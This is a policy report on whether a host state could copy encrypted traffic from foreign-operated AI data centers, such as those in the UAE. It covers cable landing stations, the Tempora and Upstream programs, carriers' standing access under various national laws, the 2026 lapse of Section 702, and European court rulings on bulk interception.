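# Host-State Interception of Encrypted Data-Center Traffic at Cable Landings and National Carriers

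## The path from a data center to the cable, and the argument from encryption

A data center receives and sends nearly all its data through optical fiber. Even when a foreign company operates the site, the fiber first crosses the territory of the host state, the state where the data center is located, and telecommunications companies subject to that state's law run much of the equipment along the way. The host state can therefore try to intercept traffic, meaning copy it in transit, either by covertly tapping the fiber or with a company's help. Operators protect themselves with encryption, which turns data into ciphertext that nobody can read without a secret key. A common view is that a state that collects only ciphertext therefore learns nothing worth having.

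The question has become practical because AI developers now put very large data centers abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues, in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, found that US companies operate 48 percent of the 775 non-US data center projects in their dataset. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), announced a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi as the start of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, with the Emirati company G42 leading a consortium that includes US partners. At full size, the campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus, are due this year, though Zanon found progress hard to establish. The country's national security adviser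 controls G42.

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published in August 2026 by Brookings, a Washington research institute, is a scoping paper for a nine-month series. It names the theft of weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), covert access that would permit surveillance or manipulation, and host governments' legal powers to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. It adds that even close allies have legal and intelligence frameworks that do not always fit US interests. The paper notes that intelligence services have targeted telecommunications abroad for decades, but it does not examine the network path outside the data center. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) also leaves out the network path and focuses on rivals who rent neighboring racks in the same facility.

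### From the server hall to the sea

Suppose a server in Abu Dhabi sends a file to a site in Europe. On a typical route, the server passes the file to switches inside the hall, which forward it to routers at the edge of the site. Optical equipment then puts the data onto a wavelength, one color of light in the fiber, which carries its own stream of typically 100 to 800 gigabits a second. An operator that has the building to itself usually owns all of this equipment. Many companies instead use colocation, in which several tenants rent racks under one roof and share its network connections. Over nine in ten of the world's public data centers work this way, and Shah and Feldman put colocation's share of all computing capacity at about 20 percent. In these buildings, the landlord controls the room where the outside fibers come in.

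Outside the data center's fence, the signal enters metropolitan fiber, the cables that run under and around a city. This stretch normally belongs to a carrier, a telecommunications company that owns or runs fiber and exchanges. A large customer can lease an entire unlit strand and attach its own equipment at both ends, so that no carrier's machine handles the signal. The strand still lies in the carrier's ducts, where the carrier's technicians can reach it.

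The strand leads to the carrier's exchange, where streams from many customers meet and routers choose an onward path for ordinary internet traffic. Some carriers are private companies, and others are wholly or partly state-owned. The Emirati state is the majority owner of e&, formerly Etisalat. The company's sales page, *Capacity Hub*, advertises more than 20 land and submarine cable systems and a hub in Fujairah, on the east coast of the United Arab Emirates, that passes traffic on to Europe, Asia and Africa. It also offers connections to cables that do not land in the company's own stations.

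Long-distance land fiber then carries the file to a cable landing station, the building where a submarine cable joins the land network. The station can also power the cable and serve as a point of interconnection, according to the US Senate Commerce Committee. Near the waterline, a buried chamber called a beach manhole joins the land section of the cable to the sea section. Gallagher (2022), in *Undersea Telecommunication Cables*, groups the manhole and the landing station as the "dry plant" of a cable system. Interception is easier where many cables land in one area. The UAE's submarine cables largely land in Fujairah, according to *Navigating Hostile Waters* by TeleGeography, a telecommunications data firm, although the country also has land links to its neighbors.

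The company that owns the cable often does not own the station. 2Africa, a 45,000-kilometer system, belongs to a consortium of eight companies that includes Meta, Orange, Vodafone and China Mobile International. In the UAE, e& is the landing partner, and Zawya's *UAE's e& to land world's largest subsea cable* says it is responsible for building and maintaining the landing infrastructure. Semafor's *Gulf expands data connectivity with new subsea cable system* (2026) reported that the cable was connected to e&'s SmartHub data center by February 2026.

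Carrier consortia once built most submarine cables, and private builders joined them in the late 1990s. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are now major investors. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) lists more than 60 cables in which content providers have holdings, up from 20 when the list began in 2017. A handful of content providers use 74 percent of the world's international capacity, according to TeleGeography. The operator of an AI data center may therefore own the fiber that carries its traffic across the ocean. Owning the fiber removes an outside company from the sea crossing but changes much less on shore, where the cable still lands in a building on the host state's territory, often one that a local carrier maintains.

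Fortune's *Gulf AI boom is driving the race to control the data highways* (2026) reports that Ooredoo, the Qatari carrier, wants to own the cables, the landing stations and the land fiber behind them. It has partnered with the Emirati carrier du to land a new system in the UAE. Gulf governments are also financing overland fiber through Syria, Iraq and East Africa, so that a blocked strait or a cut cable does not isolate them. These routes add resilience, as Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* notes, but they weaken confidentiality, because each state that a land route crosses has a chance to copy the traffic.

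The file goes through the same stages in reverse at the European end, under another state's law. Every submarine cable has at least two landing points, so even the simplest route gives at least two governments physical access.

### What leaves the building

Most of the data that moves inside an AI data center never reaches a carrier's network. During a training run, the sustained computation that produces or changes a model's weights, thousands of chips exchange intermediate results over the site's internal network. The traffic that leaves the site falls into a few kinds, which the table describes based on how such systems generally work, not on measurements at a particular site.

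| Traffic | Direction | Timing | What a reader with the key would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests and answers | Both ways | All day, rising and falling with customers' working hours | Customers' questions and the model's replies |
| Training data | In | In bulk, before a run and sometimes during it | The material from which the model learns |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of weights and training state) | Out, if the operator keeps copies elsewhere | At intervals during a run | The model as it stands so far |
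| Weight transfers | In or out | When the developer moves or releases a model | The finished model |
| Logs | Out | A steady trickle | Faults, load, names of jobs |
| Remote administration | Both ways | Whenever engineers abroad work on the site | Commands and credentials, and perhaps a way in |

The mix of traffic depends on what the site is for. Brookings points out that inference, the computing that answers users' queries, benefits from being close to those users, while training can happen almost anywhere. A site that only answers queries would occasionally receive a set of weights and otherwise exchange small messages with many customers. A training site would exchange much larger files with few correspondents. Remote administration appears to make up very little of the traffic, but its interception could do the most damage, since someone who reads an engineer's credentials may no longer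 need access to the cable.

Inter-site links, which connect data centers of the same operator, already account for much of the demand on the big ocean routes because content providers need to link their data centers, according to TeleGeography's *Frequently asked questions about undersea submarine cables*. They could also become important within a single host state. After Iranian attacks, the UAE began to revise its plan for one large campus and will probably spread the capacity over a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six people familiar with the matter. If the operator then split one training run across several of those sites, the data the chips exchange would leave the building and travel on domestic fiber. Nobody has announced such a run in the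 UAE.

### Packets, headers, keys and ciphertext

To send a file over a network, the sending machine cuts it into packets. On the public internet these rarely exceed about 1,500 bytes, so a one-gigabyte file becomes some 700,000 packets. Each packet has a payload, which is a slice of the file, and one or more headers, which hold the information that equipment along the route needs for delivery, including the sender's and receiver's addresses, the packet's length, and often a sequence number.

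Encryption combines the payload with a key, a secret string of bits that the two ends share, to produce ciphertext. The receiver uses the key to recover the payload. Someone without the key could in principle try every possible one, but a 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many for any computer to try. A state that wants the content of well-encrypted traffic therefore tries to get the key, exploit a flaw in the software, or reach the data where it is unencrypted.

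Encryption does not change when data is sent, and it barely changes its length, since common methods add only a few bytes. Every router on the way must also be able to read an address in some header to forward a packet. How much more an outsider can read depends on the method, and the main ones (MACsec, IPsec, TLS and encryption in the optical equipment) differ considerably in the fields they hide.

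### The argument from encryption

With these terms the common view can take a form precise enough to test:

1. The host state can copy the traffic that leaves the data center.
2. All of that traffic travels as ciphertext.
3. The keys are out of the state's reach.
4. Ciphertext discloses nothing worth having.

Therefore the host state learns nothing worth having.

Much of the appeal of the argument from encryption is that it grants the host state access to every fiber in the country and still reaches a reassuring conclusion. The conclusion does not depend on this concession, since a state that could not copy the traffic would get nothing from the network anyway. The concession is sensible, because British and American agencies did copy cable traffic in bulk under the programs known as Tempora and Upstream. However, the conclusion covers only the network path. A host state may also send officers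 into the data center or order the operator to hand over data, and encryption on the cable prevents neither. Unlike with those methods, the state can intercept traffic on the carrier's side without the operator knowing.

European privacy regulators have considered a similar argument about personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, assumes in its recommendations on sending personal data abroad that foreign authorities may copy data on the lines and may also alter or suppress part of a communication (EDPB, 2021). It accepts encryption in transit as an effective protection only if eight conditions are met. Among them, the protocols must withstand the resources that the state in question is known to have, the parties must test their systems for vulnerabilities and possible backdoors, the implementation must be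 correct, and the exporter, or someone it trusts under an equivalent legal order, must manage the keys. The recommendations don't address model weights, but none of these conditions depends on what the bytes represent.

The claim that all traffic travels as ciphertext is false if one link is unencrypted. An operator can carefully encrypt its main inter-site links and still overlook a log feed or a contractor's maintenance connection. The state can then read only the traffic on that link, although on an administrative link that could be a lot.

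The consequences would be much worse if the claim about keys failed, and the EDPB is most pessimistic about that claim. The regulators could envision no effective technical measure for cases where a company abroad must work on data in readable form and local law gives the authorities excessive access. Encryption in transit and in storage does not suffice when that company holds the keys. The regulators allowed that later technology might change this. An AI data center ordinarily fits the description, because its chips compute on readable weights and requests, so the site must be able to decrypt them. Gulf states have proposed a legal remedy. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Emirati and Saudi "digital embassies," where foreign governments and firms would keep control of their data and systems under their own national laws, wherever the machines are. This status might put keys held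 in the building beyond the reach of a local court order, but it would depend on the host state's continued good faith and would not by itself cover the carrier's fiber outside.

The claim about keys also weakens over time. The EDPB warns that authorities may store encrypted data until they can decrypt it, and it counts encryption as effective only if decryption at that later date would no longer do harm. Model weights lose value quickly as better models appear, so a state that decrypted today's transfer in fifteen years would probably get an obsolete model. But customers' medical or diplomatic queries might still be sensitive.

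Replying to the EDPB's draft, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) objected that even end-to-end encrypted services must leave some metadata unencrypted to make the transfer, including IP addresses and connection information. Metadata is whatever an observer can record about a communication other than its content, such as its endpoints, time, duration and size. The association had an interest in showing that the regulators had set an impossible standard, but it was right on the technical point. The claim that ciphertext discloses nothing worth having therefore depends on what a host state could learn from metadata. It might learn that a training run has begun, how large it is and when it ends, or that a file the size of a new model left the country on a particular night. Drawing such conclusions from traffic whose content one cannot read is called traffic analysis. No known published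 experiment shows an observer at a landing station identifying a training run this way, and the evidence does not support a confident answer about whether it is possible.

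## How Tempora and Upstream collection tapped the cables

The argument from encryption starts from the premise that the host state has a copy of everything that leaves the data center. Two programs show how states have obtained such copies. In Tempora, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, copied traffic from submarine cables and held part of it for several days. In Upstream collection, its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), takes messages in transit from the networks of large US carriers. Both programs became publicly known from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The evidence about them includes an official review, court filings, leaked internal pages and press reports, some of which misread the leaks.

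### Splitting the light

A fiber carries data as rapid changes in a beam of light. An optical splitter is a piece of glass that divides the beam's power between two outgoing fibers, each of which carries all the data in a weaker signal. In an even split, each branch gets half the light, which receivers can usually tolerate. One branch goes on to the original destination and the other goes to the interceptor. The splitter has no network address and doesn't alter the packets, so the computers at either end cannot detect it. An engineer who monitors the light level on the link might notice the drop, but a carrier that installs the splitter in its own building can pass the work off as maintenance.

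Before analysts can use the copied beam, machines must separate the wavelengths, turn the light back into bits, find where each packet begins and ends, and put the packets of one exchange back together. GCHQ calls the last step "sessionise", according to *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance*, a digest of the leaks by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. No agency can store everything that crosses a busy cable, so filters then choose what to keep, either by target or in bulk. Selection by target keeps only the messages that match something the agency already knows, such as a suspect's email address. Bulk collection keeps whole categories of traffic, whoever sent it, so that analysts can search it afterwards.

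The clearest example of a splitter comes from an AT&T building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. According to a filing in *Hepting et al v. AT&T Corp. et al*, AT&T technician Mark Klein disclosed that a special cabinet there fed a "secret room" on the sixth floor, Room 641A. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, built its lawsuits on his account. EFF's diagram, based on his testimony, shows the splitter on the fibers between AT&T's customers and its peering links, where the company exchanged traffic with other networks.

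J. Scott Marcus, a former adviser to the US telecommunications regulator, analyzed Klein's documents for the plaintiffs. He found that the equipment intercepted all the peering traffic at the site but apparently not the traffic within AT&T's own network, according to *AT&T admits to spy room*. He estimated that such installations could have captured up to 10 percent of US domestic internet traffic. The room's machines also connected to a separate national network of 155-megabit lines, which Marcus expected to lead to the NSA. Those lines could hardly have carried a copy of all the traffic, so the room probably filtered it on site.

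Twelve years after Klein came forward, Reid (2018), another expert for the plaintiffs, wrote in *Brian Reid declaration* that their communications had "very likely" passed through the site and that the splitters had very likely copied them. The evidence for the splitter is good, because Klein worked in the building and had AT&T's own documents. But experts hired by the plaintiffs only inferred what the machines behind it did, and the courts dismissed the lawsuits without deciding that question.

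### Upstream collection

US officials have confirmed the general method but not the room. In a December 2013 court declaration quoted by EFF, the NSA's deputy director Frances Fleisch said that the agency collects communications with the compelled help of service providers "as they transit Internet 'backbone' facilities within the United States." The fullest official account is the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency. PCLOB's members and staff received classified briefings, and the board persuaded the intelligence agencies to declassify more facts for publication.

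Section 702 is the part of US surveillance law, added in 2008, that lets the government target foreigners outside the country with the compelled help of American companies. For internet traffic, the Upstream procedure runs as follows:

1. An NSA analyst chooses a selector, such as an email address, that a foreign target uses. A keyword or a person's name does not qualify.
2. The government sends the selector to a company that controls part of the internet backbone, which must help to acquire matching traffic from its circuits.
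3. A filter removes traffic that appears to be purely domestic, partly by looking at the IP addresses.
4. A second screen keeps only the transactions that contain a selector, and these enter the NSA's databases.

A transaction is any set of data that travels together in a form that a device on the internet can understand. It may be one email or a bundle of many. The NSA's equipment could not reliably tell them apart at the moment of collection, so it took the whole bundle if one message in it matched. About a tenth of the transactions acquired in 2011 were bundles. In at least 1.3 million bundles a year, the user was a person abroad who was not the target. The board doubted that better engineering could solve this problem, because providers keep changing their protocols and even a perfect filter would soon be out of date. The filter meant to exclude domestic messages also had an error rate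 of up to 0.197 percent, which could mean tens of thousands of wholly domestic messages a year.

Until 2017, Upstream also collected messages that were neither to nor from a target but mentioned the target's address in the body. This "about" collection depended on machines scanning the bodies of messages as they crossed the backbone. The NSA ended it after disclosing that its analysts had broken the court's rules for searching Upstream data.

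The NSA acquired about 26.5 million internet transactions through Upstream collection in 2011. Most of the internet messages collected under Section 702 came through PRISM, in which companies such as email providers hand over the messages of a targeted account. Those companies hold the messages in readable form, while a backbone carrier has only the traffic that crosses its fiber.

The figure of 26.5 million does not measure how much traffic the equipment examined. EFF divides the process into copying, filtering, searching and storing, and notes that the government calls communications "collected" only once they are stored. Machines must inspect everything on the chosen circuits to find the matches that Upstream collection keeps.

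### Tempora's access to the cables

Like the NSA, GCHQ depended on companies for access. Secret agreements with firms gave it at least 114 access points to 63 submarine cables or landing stations, according to Open Rights Group. In August 2013, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung named seven of the firms: BT, Verizon Business, Vodafone Cable, Global Crossing, Level 3, Viatel and Interoute. Each had a codename, such as "Remedy" for BT. *Enemies of the Internet 2014* (2014), a survey of online surveillance, also names the seven and locates the wiretaps in cable landing stations. Open Rights Group's *Tempora* reports that the companies would not discuss the program and that several said the law obliged them to cooperate.

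A company did not have to own a cable to give GCHQ access to it. The leaked list from 2010 separates companies that owned a share of a cable from those that only had a long-term right to use some of its capacity. GCHQ could potentially reach TAT-14, a cable that carried traffic to Germany, through any of four part-owners. For a cable between Denmark and Poland, it relied on BT, which had rights to capacity but did not own the cable.

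Open Rights Group's digest also describes a case closer to the situation in the Gulf. The Indian company Reliance Globalcom owned a cable system that landed in Cornwall, in southwest England, where its landing partner was Cable & Wireless, a British carrier that Vodafone bought in 2012. The leaked documents indicate that GCHQ used the landing partner's position to break into Reliance's system. GCHQ also seconded an employee to Cable & Wireless and paid the carrier millions of pounds. Vodafone maintained that it had only complied with lawful warrants. In the UAE, e& is the landing partner for 2Africa. There is no public evidence that e& has used its position this way, but the Cornish case suggests that a foreign owner should not assume its landing partner will keep the local intelligence service out.

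States other than the host may also have access. GCHQ had an interception site at Seeb in northern Oman that copied traffic from Persian Gulf cables and could process large amounts of it locally. Traffic from a data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore be exposed to a third country's agency soon after it leaves Emirati waters.

### How much Tempora took

Trials of Tempora began in 2008, with Bude, a GCHQ station near the Cornish landing points, as the pilot site, and the system went into operation in 2011. ISPreview's *GCHQ UK Caught Snooping on Transatlantic Fibre Optic Connections* (2013), which relays The Guardian's first report, states that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fiber-optic cables and could draw on about 46 at a time. The figure of 200 probably refers to channels rather than whole cables. The leaked documents count 10-gigabit channels, which correspond to single wavelengths, and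 one cable carries many of these. *Enemies of the Internet 2014* counted only 263 submarine cables worldwide, and GCHQ's own list covered 63 cables or landing stations. Der Spiegel, cited by Open Rights Group, reported that the agency was equipped to read 200 channels.

The best source for the smaller number is a leaked page from GCHQ's internal wiki (GCHQ, 2012), which describes the system as of May 2012. It lists 46 links of 10 gigabits a second at three processing centers, which Open Rights Group takes to be Cheltenham, Bude and Oman. The stated aim was to feed the "best 7.5%" of GCHQ's access into the system. A separate leaked document puts that access at 592 channels in 2010, of which 46 would be 7.8 percent. The two percentages are close enough that each document gives the other some support.

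From each link, the system kept broad categories of traffic, including web, email, chat, internet telephony and VPNs, the tunnels companies use to connect their offices. It blocked high-volume, low-value traffic such as file-sharing downloads. GCHQ said it kept about 30 percent of the traffic. Some press accounts reversed the figure. The Guardian, for example, reported that the first filter cut the volume by about 30 percent. IBTimes UK's *Edward Snowden* reports that Snowden went further and called Tempora a "full take" that missed nothing. GCHQ's technical page deserves more trust on this point because its readers needed to know which data the system held.

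GCHQ held full sessions for three working days and metadata for 30 days. Links running at full capacity would fill such a store with about 4.5 petabytes in three days. Analysts could search the stored traffic for things they had not thought to look for when it passed. The NSA also had access to the system. NSA (2012), an internal notice inviting the agency's analysts to apply for accounts, says that Tempora "slows down" a large part of the internet. It claims that the system used over 1,000 machines to process more than 40 billion pieces of content a day, and that 300 analysts had produced over 200 intelligence reports from it during a five-month evaluation. The notice was promotional, and no outsider has checked its figures. A piece of content is also a different unit from an Upstream transaction, but comparing 40 billion pieces a day with 73,000 Upstream transactions gives a rough idea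 of how much the two methods differed in scale.

Tempora also used selection. GCHQ had chosen about 40,000 selectors and the NSA 31,000, according to press reports that Open Rights Group quotes, and matching traffic went into long-term storage. Unlike in Upstream collection, the remaining traffic stayed searchable for a few days.

GCHQ kept metadata longer than content because it takes far less space. It had been storing metadata in bulk well before Tempora, in a repository called Black Hole. The Intercept (2015) found in leaked documents that Black Hole took in more than 1.1 trillion metadata records between August 2007 and March 2009, with about 10 billion new ones a day. At that rate the total would have built up in under four months, so the intake must have grown steeply during the period. GCHQ evidently thought metadata was worth storing on a very large scale even without content, but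 these were mostly records of people's online activities. Their value to the agency does not establish that similar records would disclose anything about a computing site.

*The Snowden Allegations*, an annex to an official British report on surveillance law, summarized the leaks without endorsing them and noted that the government had neither confirmed nor denied any of the alleged programs except PRISM. When campaign groups brought a case before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services, the judges referred to the "alleged Tempora interception operation" because the government had offered no explanation of it. Britain has since given bulk interception an explicit basis in statute, but the evidence for Tempora's scale still depends on leaks. The NSA, by contrast, has admitted the main steps of Upstream collection in court.

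### Encrypted traffic in the two systems

Much of the web was still unencrypted in 2012, and both systems took advantage of that. Upstream's final screen looks for a selector such as an email address, which it cannot find if that part of the message is encrypted. In its notice, the NSA praised Tempora for "content-based discovery," which has the same limit because analysts cannot search the text of a session that reaches them encrypted.

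Other parts of the system do not depend on readable content. The American filter for domestic traffic uses IP addresses, which stay readable when the content is encrypted. GCHQ could also select traffic for Tempora by technology type or by IP subnet, a block of neighboring addresses. It kept VPN traffic as a category, although many VPNs encrypt whatever passes through them. The wiki page does not explain why, but GCHQ may have wanted the unencrypted or badly configured tunnels, or the metadata, or hoped to decrypt some of the traffic later. The Tempora and Upstream documents do not show either agency reading well-encrypted traffic copied from a cable.

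The wiki page mentions a way around encryption. GCHQ listed support for "CNE" (computer network exploitation, which means breaking into machines) among the buffer's uses. An analyst who learns from a cable which computers an engineer connects to, and when, has a list of machines worth attacking. By breaking into one, the agency could get the data before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted.

The documents describe searches for the communications of people and organizations, and do not show either agency trying to learn what a data center was computing. MUSCULAR, which the NSA's notice names as another GCHQ source, copied traffic between the data centers of Google and Yahoo, but the agencies wanted the users' messages and account data. Tempora and Upstream predate the present AI industry, so the lack of any mention of training runs or weights is weak evidence of what an agency would look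 for today.

Whether a Tempora-like system would keep a transfer of model weights depends on its rules. Under the 2012 rules, the filter might have classed a very large encrypted file as high-volume, low-value traffic and dropped it along with film downloads. But if a host state listed the data center's address block as a subnet of interest, the system would keep all traffic to and from the site. GCHQ's page documents that such rules existed, but any claim that a state has applied one to an AI data center is speculation.

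Scale would be less of an obstacle for a host state interested in one campus than it was for GCHQ, which had to sort the traffic of a large part of the world. All 46 links together carried at most 460 gigabits a second, and a single modern wavelength can carry nearly as much or more. But the host state would have to watch only the fibers that lead out of the campus. Three days of traffic on a fully loaded 400-gigabit wavelength come to about 13 petabytes, which a few hundred of today's largest hard drives can hold. If the headers are readable, the state could record only those, which at 40 bytes per 1,500-byte packet would reduce the three days to about 350 terabytes.

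## Standing access through carriers and national law

GCHQ and the NSA relied on companies to copy cable traffic, and in many countries that help is now permanent. Standing access is a lasting connection between a state's collection equipment and a carrier's network. It can be based on a statute, a condition in the carrier's license, or the state's ownership of the carrier. The carrier often keeps the connection running, whereas a covert tap works only until someone at the carrier finds it.

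In many countries, standing access makes it safe to assume that the host state can copy the traffic, which is the first premise of the argument from encryption. It also gives the state information from carriers' customer records that the copied traffic does not contain.

### What the carrier adds to the copy

When an agency has standing access, the carrier installs the splitter or extra port in its own exchange, repairs it, and adds capacity as traffic grows. The agency doesn't have to find the right fiber or break into a building. A covert tap has to keep working through every repair and rerouting by technicians who don't know it is there.

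The carrier usually has to keep the interception secret as well. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, someone at a carrier who reveals a bulk interception warrant without permission can go to prison for up to five years. A data center operator's contract may oblige the carrier to report security breaches, but the carrier would not be free to report its cooperation with a lawful warrant as a breach.

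The carrier also keeps an inventory of each circuit's customer, endpoints, bandwidth and fiber or wavelength for billing and repairs. An agency tapping a cable can use this inventory to pick out, from dozens of unlabeled wavelengths, the one that joins the campus to its owner's site in Europe. A customer's order for more bandwidth is also informative, and it may reach the carrier months before any traffic flows. An operator that leases unlit strands and attaches its own equipment discloses less, because the carrier knows the route but not the capacity in use.

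Vodafone's June 2014 report on government demands in 29 countries is the best-known account of standing access from a carrier. It disclosed that authorities in a small number of these countries had direct links to Vodafone's network. The company received no interception demands there because agencies could intercept communications without asking. The Guardian put the number at about six, and Vodafone declined to name the countries, citing the safety of its staff. In nine countries, including India and Qatar, the law prohibited the company from disclosing anything about interception. A carrier has little to gain from admitting that it does not control its own network, so the disclosure is good evidence that direct links exist. However, it concerned Vodafone's customers in general and did not mention data centers.

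### Five hosts compared

| Host | What binds the carrier | Who authorizes collection |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Bulk interception warrants and notices to maintain a capability | A minister, with the approval of a Judicial Commissioner (a current or former senior judge) |
| United States | Directives under Section 702 | A special court, which approves the program for up to a year |
| Norway | A statutory duty to give the intelligence service access | Oslo District Court |
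| India | License conditions that require monitoring equipment | The home secretary, a senior civil servant |
| United Arab Emirates | State ownership and licensing | No publicly known procedure for bulk collection |

The British Act, which Parliament amended in 2024, replaced the law under which GCHQ ran Tempora. A bulk interception warrant lasts six months and must mainly concern "overseas-related" communications, meaning those sent or received by individuals outside the British Islands. A login to a British data center by an engineer in California fits that description. An automatic copy from one server to another may not, since no individual sends or receives it, but a warrant also covers other communications that the agency has to intercept to obtain the overseas-related ones.

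The Act protects metadata less than content. An analyst needs a further, targeted warrant to pick out the messages of someone in Britain, but can search for the same person's metadata without one. A minister can also order an operator to maintain the technical ability to carry out warrants. The Act counts anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the country as an operator, so this duty could probably apply to an AI company that runs its own links between its sites.

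Norway's Intelligence Service Act of 2020 requires companies that carry traffic across the border to let the foreign intelligence service copy it. Filters try to remove communications between people in Norway, and the service may keep metadata from the rest in bulk for up to 18 months. It may collect content only for a particular target and with court approval. Parliament therefore judged metadata useful even without content, but it was thinking of terrorists, spies and cyberattacks, so its judgment only indirectly supports the idea that metadata could reveal what a data center is doing.

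In India, carriers' duty to provide access comes mainly from their licenses. Operators of international gateways have had to provide monitoring facilities for the security agencies at their own expense, and the Financial Times reported in 2023 that the requirement extends to cable landing stations. The same licenses prohibited carriers from using bulk encryption equipment in their networks, although customers could still encrypt their own data. The Telecommunications Act 2023 is replacing the licenses with authorizations and keeps the government's power to intercept. Under rules issued in December 2024, a committee of officials reviews interception orders without a judge.

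The UAE has published no comparable scheme. Its two main carriers, e& and du, both have state shareholders, and a government that controls a carrier's board and license can arrange access without publishing an order. There is no public proof of a permanent intelligence connection, but the carriers' equipment and past conduct make one plausible. They already filter internet traffic at the regulator's direction, so they have equipment that inspects it. In 2009, Etisalat, as e& was then called, also sent its BlackBerry customers a software update that it described as an improvement to network performance but that the phone's maker identified as surveillance software. The update affected handsets rather than cables, but it suggests that the carrier was willing to act against its own customers.

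The reported British site at Seeb, in neighboring Oman, could hardly have operated for years without the Omani government's consent. A host can therefore share its access to the cables with an ally.

### The United States and the lapse of Section 702

Unlike the British and Norwegian laws, Section 702 has an expiry date, set by Congress. Every year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures the agencies will follow. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews them, and the government then sends directives to providers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The court does not approve individual targets, who number nearly 350,000 a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). A provider can ask the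 court to set a directive aside, but its customers have no such procedure and would not normally know that a directive existed.

When a foreign company has a data center in the United States, US law protects its American subsidiary better than its head office. A subsidiary incorporated in the US generally counts as a US person, whom the government may not target under Section 702, but the parent company abroad does not. Huddle and Ashcroft's *Guide to Section 702 Reform* explains that upstream providers may have to hand over traffic to or from a particular IP address. The NSA could therefore select traffic between the head office and the American site even if it could not decrypt that traffic.

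The law requires a foreign intelligence purpose. The court has authorized collection on counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). A private AI company does not obviously fit any of these categories, but one owned by a foreign government might.

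In 2024, Congress greatly widened the range of companies that may receive directives. One company had challenged a directive, and in 2022 and 2023 two courts agreed that it was not the kind of provider the law covered. The company's name remains classified, but NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, which summarizes a New York Times story, says the dispute concerned whether a data center had to comply. The law had previously covered telecommunications carriers, email and cloud companies, and other communication providers with access to messages. Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, but excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants.

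The landlord of a colocation building, who controls the room where outside fibers enter, appears to fit the new wording. The U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, which shields helpers from lawsuits, had already listed landlords and custodians among those who might have to assist. Some lawyers consider the change modest because a provider must still be able to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad, but that condition would exclude few commercial data centers.

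In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to limit the change in definition to the type of service in the court case, which very few companies offered. The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of those companies and to report every six months on its use of the definition. More than 20 organizations asked the government to declassify the fact that the provision was meant to reach data centers, according to EPIC's *Wired* (2024). The committee's chairman had promised to write the narrow reading into law, but Congress did not do so that year. Advocates quoted by The Intercept (2024) warned that a new administration could drop the department's promise. A bill in the current U.S. Congress would repeal the wider definition.

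Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it to April 30 after Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections blocked longer renewals, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. It then added 45 days. On June 5, the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House's three-year renewal bill, and the law lapsed a week later. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) attributes the final failure partly to Democrats' objections to President Trump's choice of intelligence chief.

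However, the agencies kept their access after the lapse. Court orders issued before it remain valid until their end dates, and the current orders run until March 17, 2027. The new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that relays The Intercept's reporting. He still wanted a prompt renewal because companies might begin to refuse to cooperate.

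His concern was reasonable, since some carriers had warned before the deadline that they might stop collecting for fear of legal liability (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). By November 2026, Jim Himes, the senior House Democrat on intelligence, was urging Republicans to renew the law before the new Congress met (Mother Jones, *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program*, 2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress not to slip a renewal into a must-pass bill (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*).

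### What the courts require

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined the British rules that preceded the 2016 Act. It held that bulk interception does not by itself violate the right to privacy but requires safeguards at every stage, from the first warrant to later review. The British rules failed because no independent body approved the warrants, the applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and no one had to approve selectors linked to particular people before analysts used them. The 2016 Act had by then introduced the Judicial Commissioners.

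The judges also reasoned that a message's content might be encrypted, and might reveal little even if decrypted, while the accompanying data could reveal the identities and locations of the sender and recipient. They therefore refused to assume that collecting metadata intrudes less than collecting content. This contradicts the claim that encrypted traffic reveals nothing useful, at least for people's communications. The case did not raise the question of what metadata might reveal about a training run.

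In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that people living abroad could complain about interception carried out in Britain. A foreign AI company might bring a similar claim, although it would first need some reason to think the state had intercepted its traffic.

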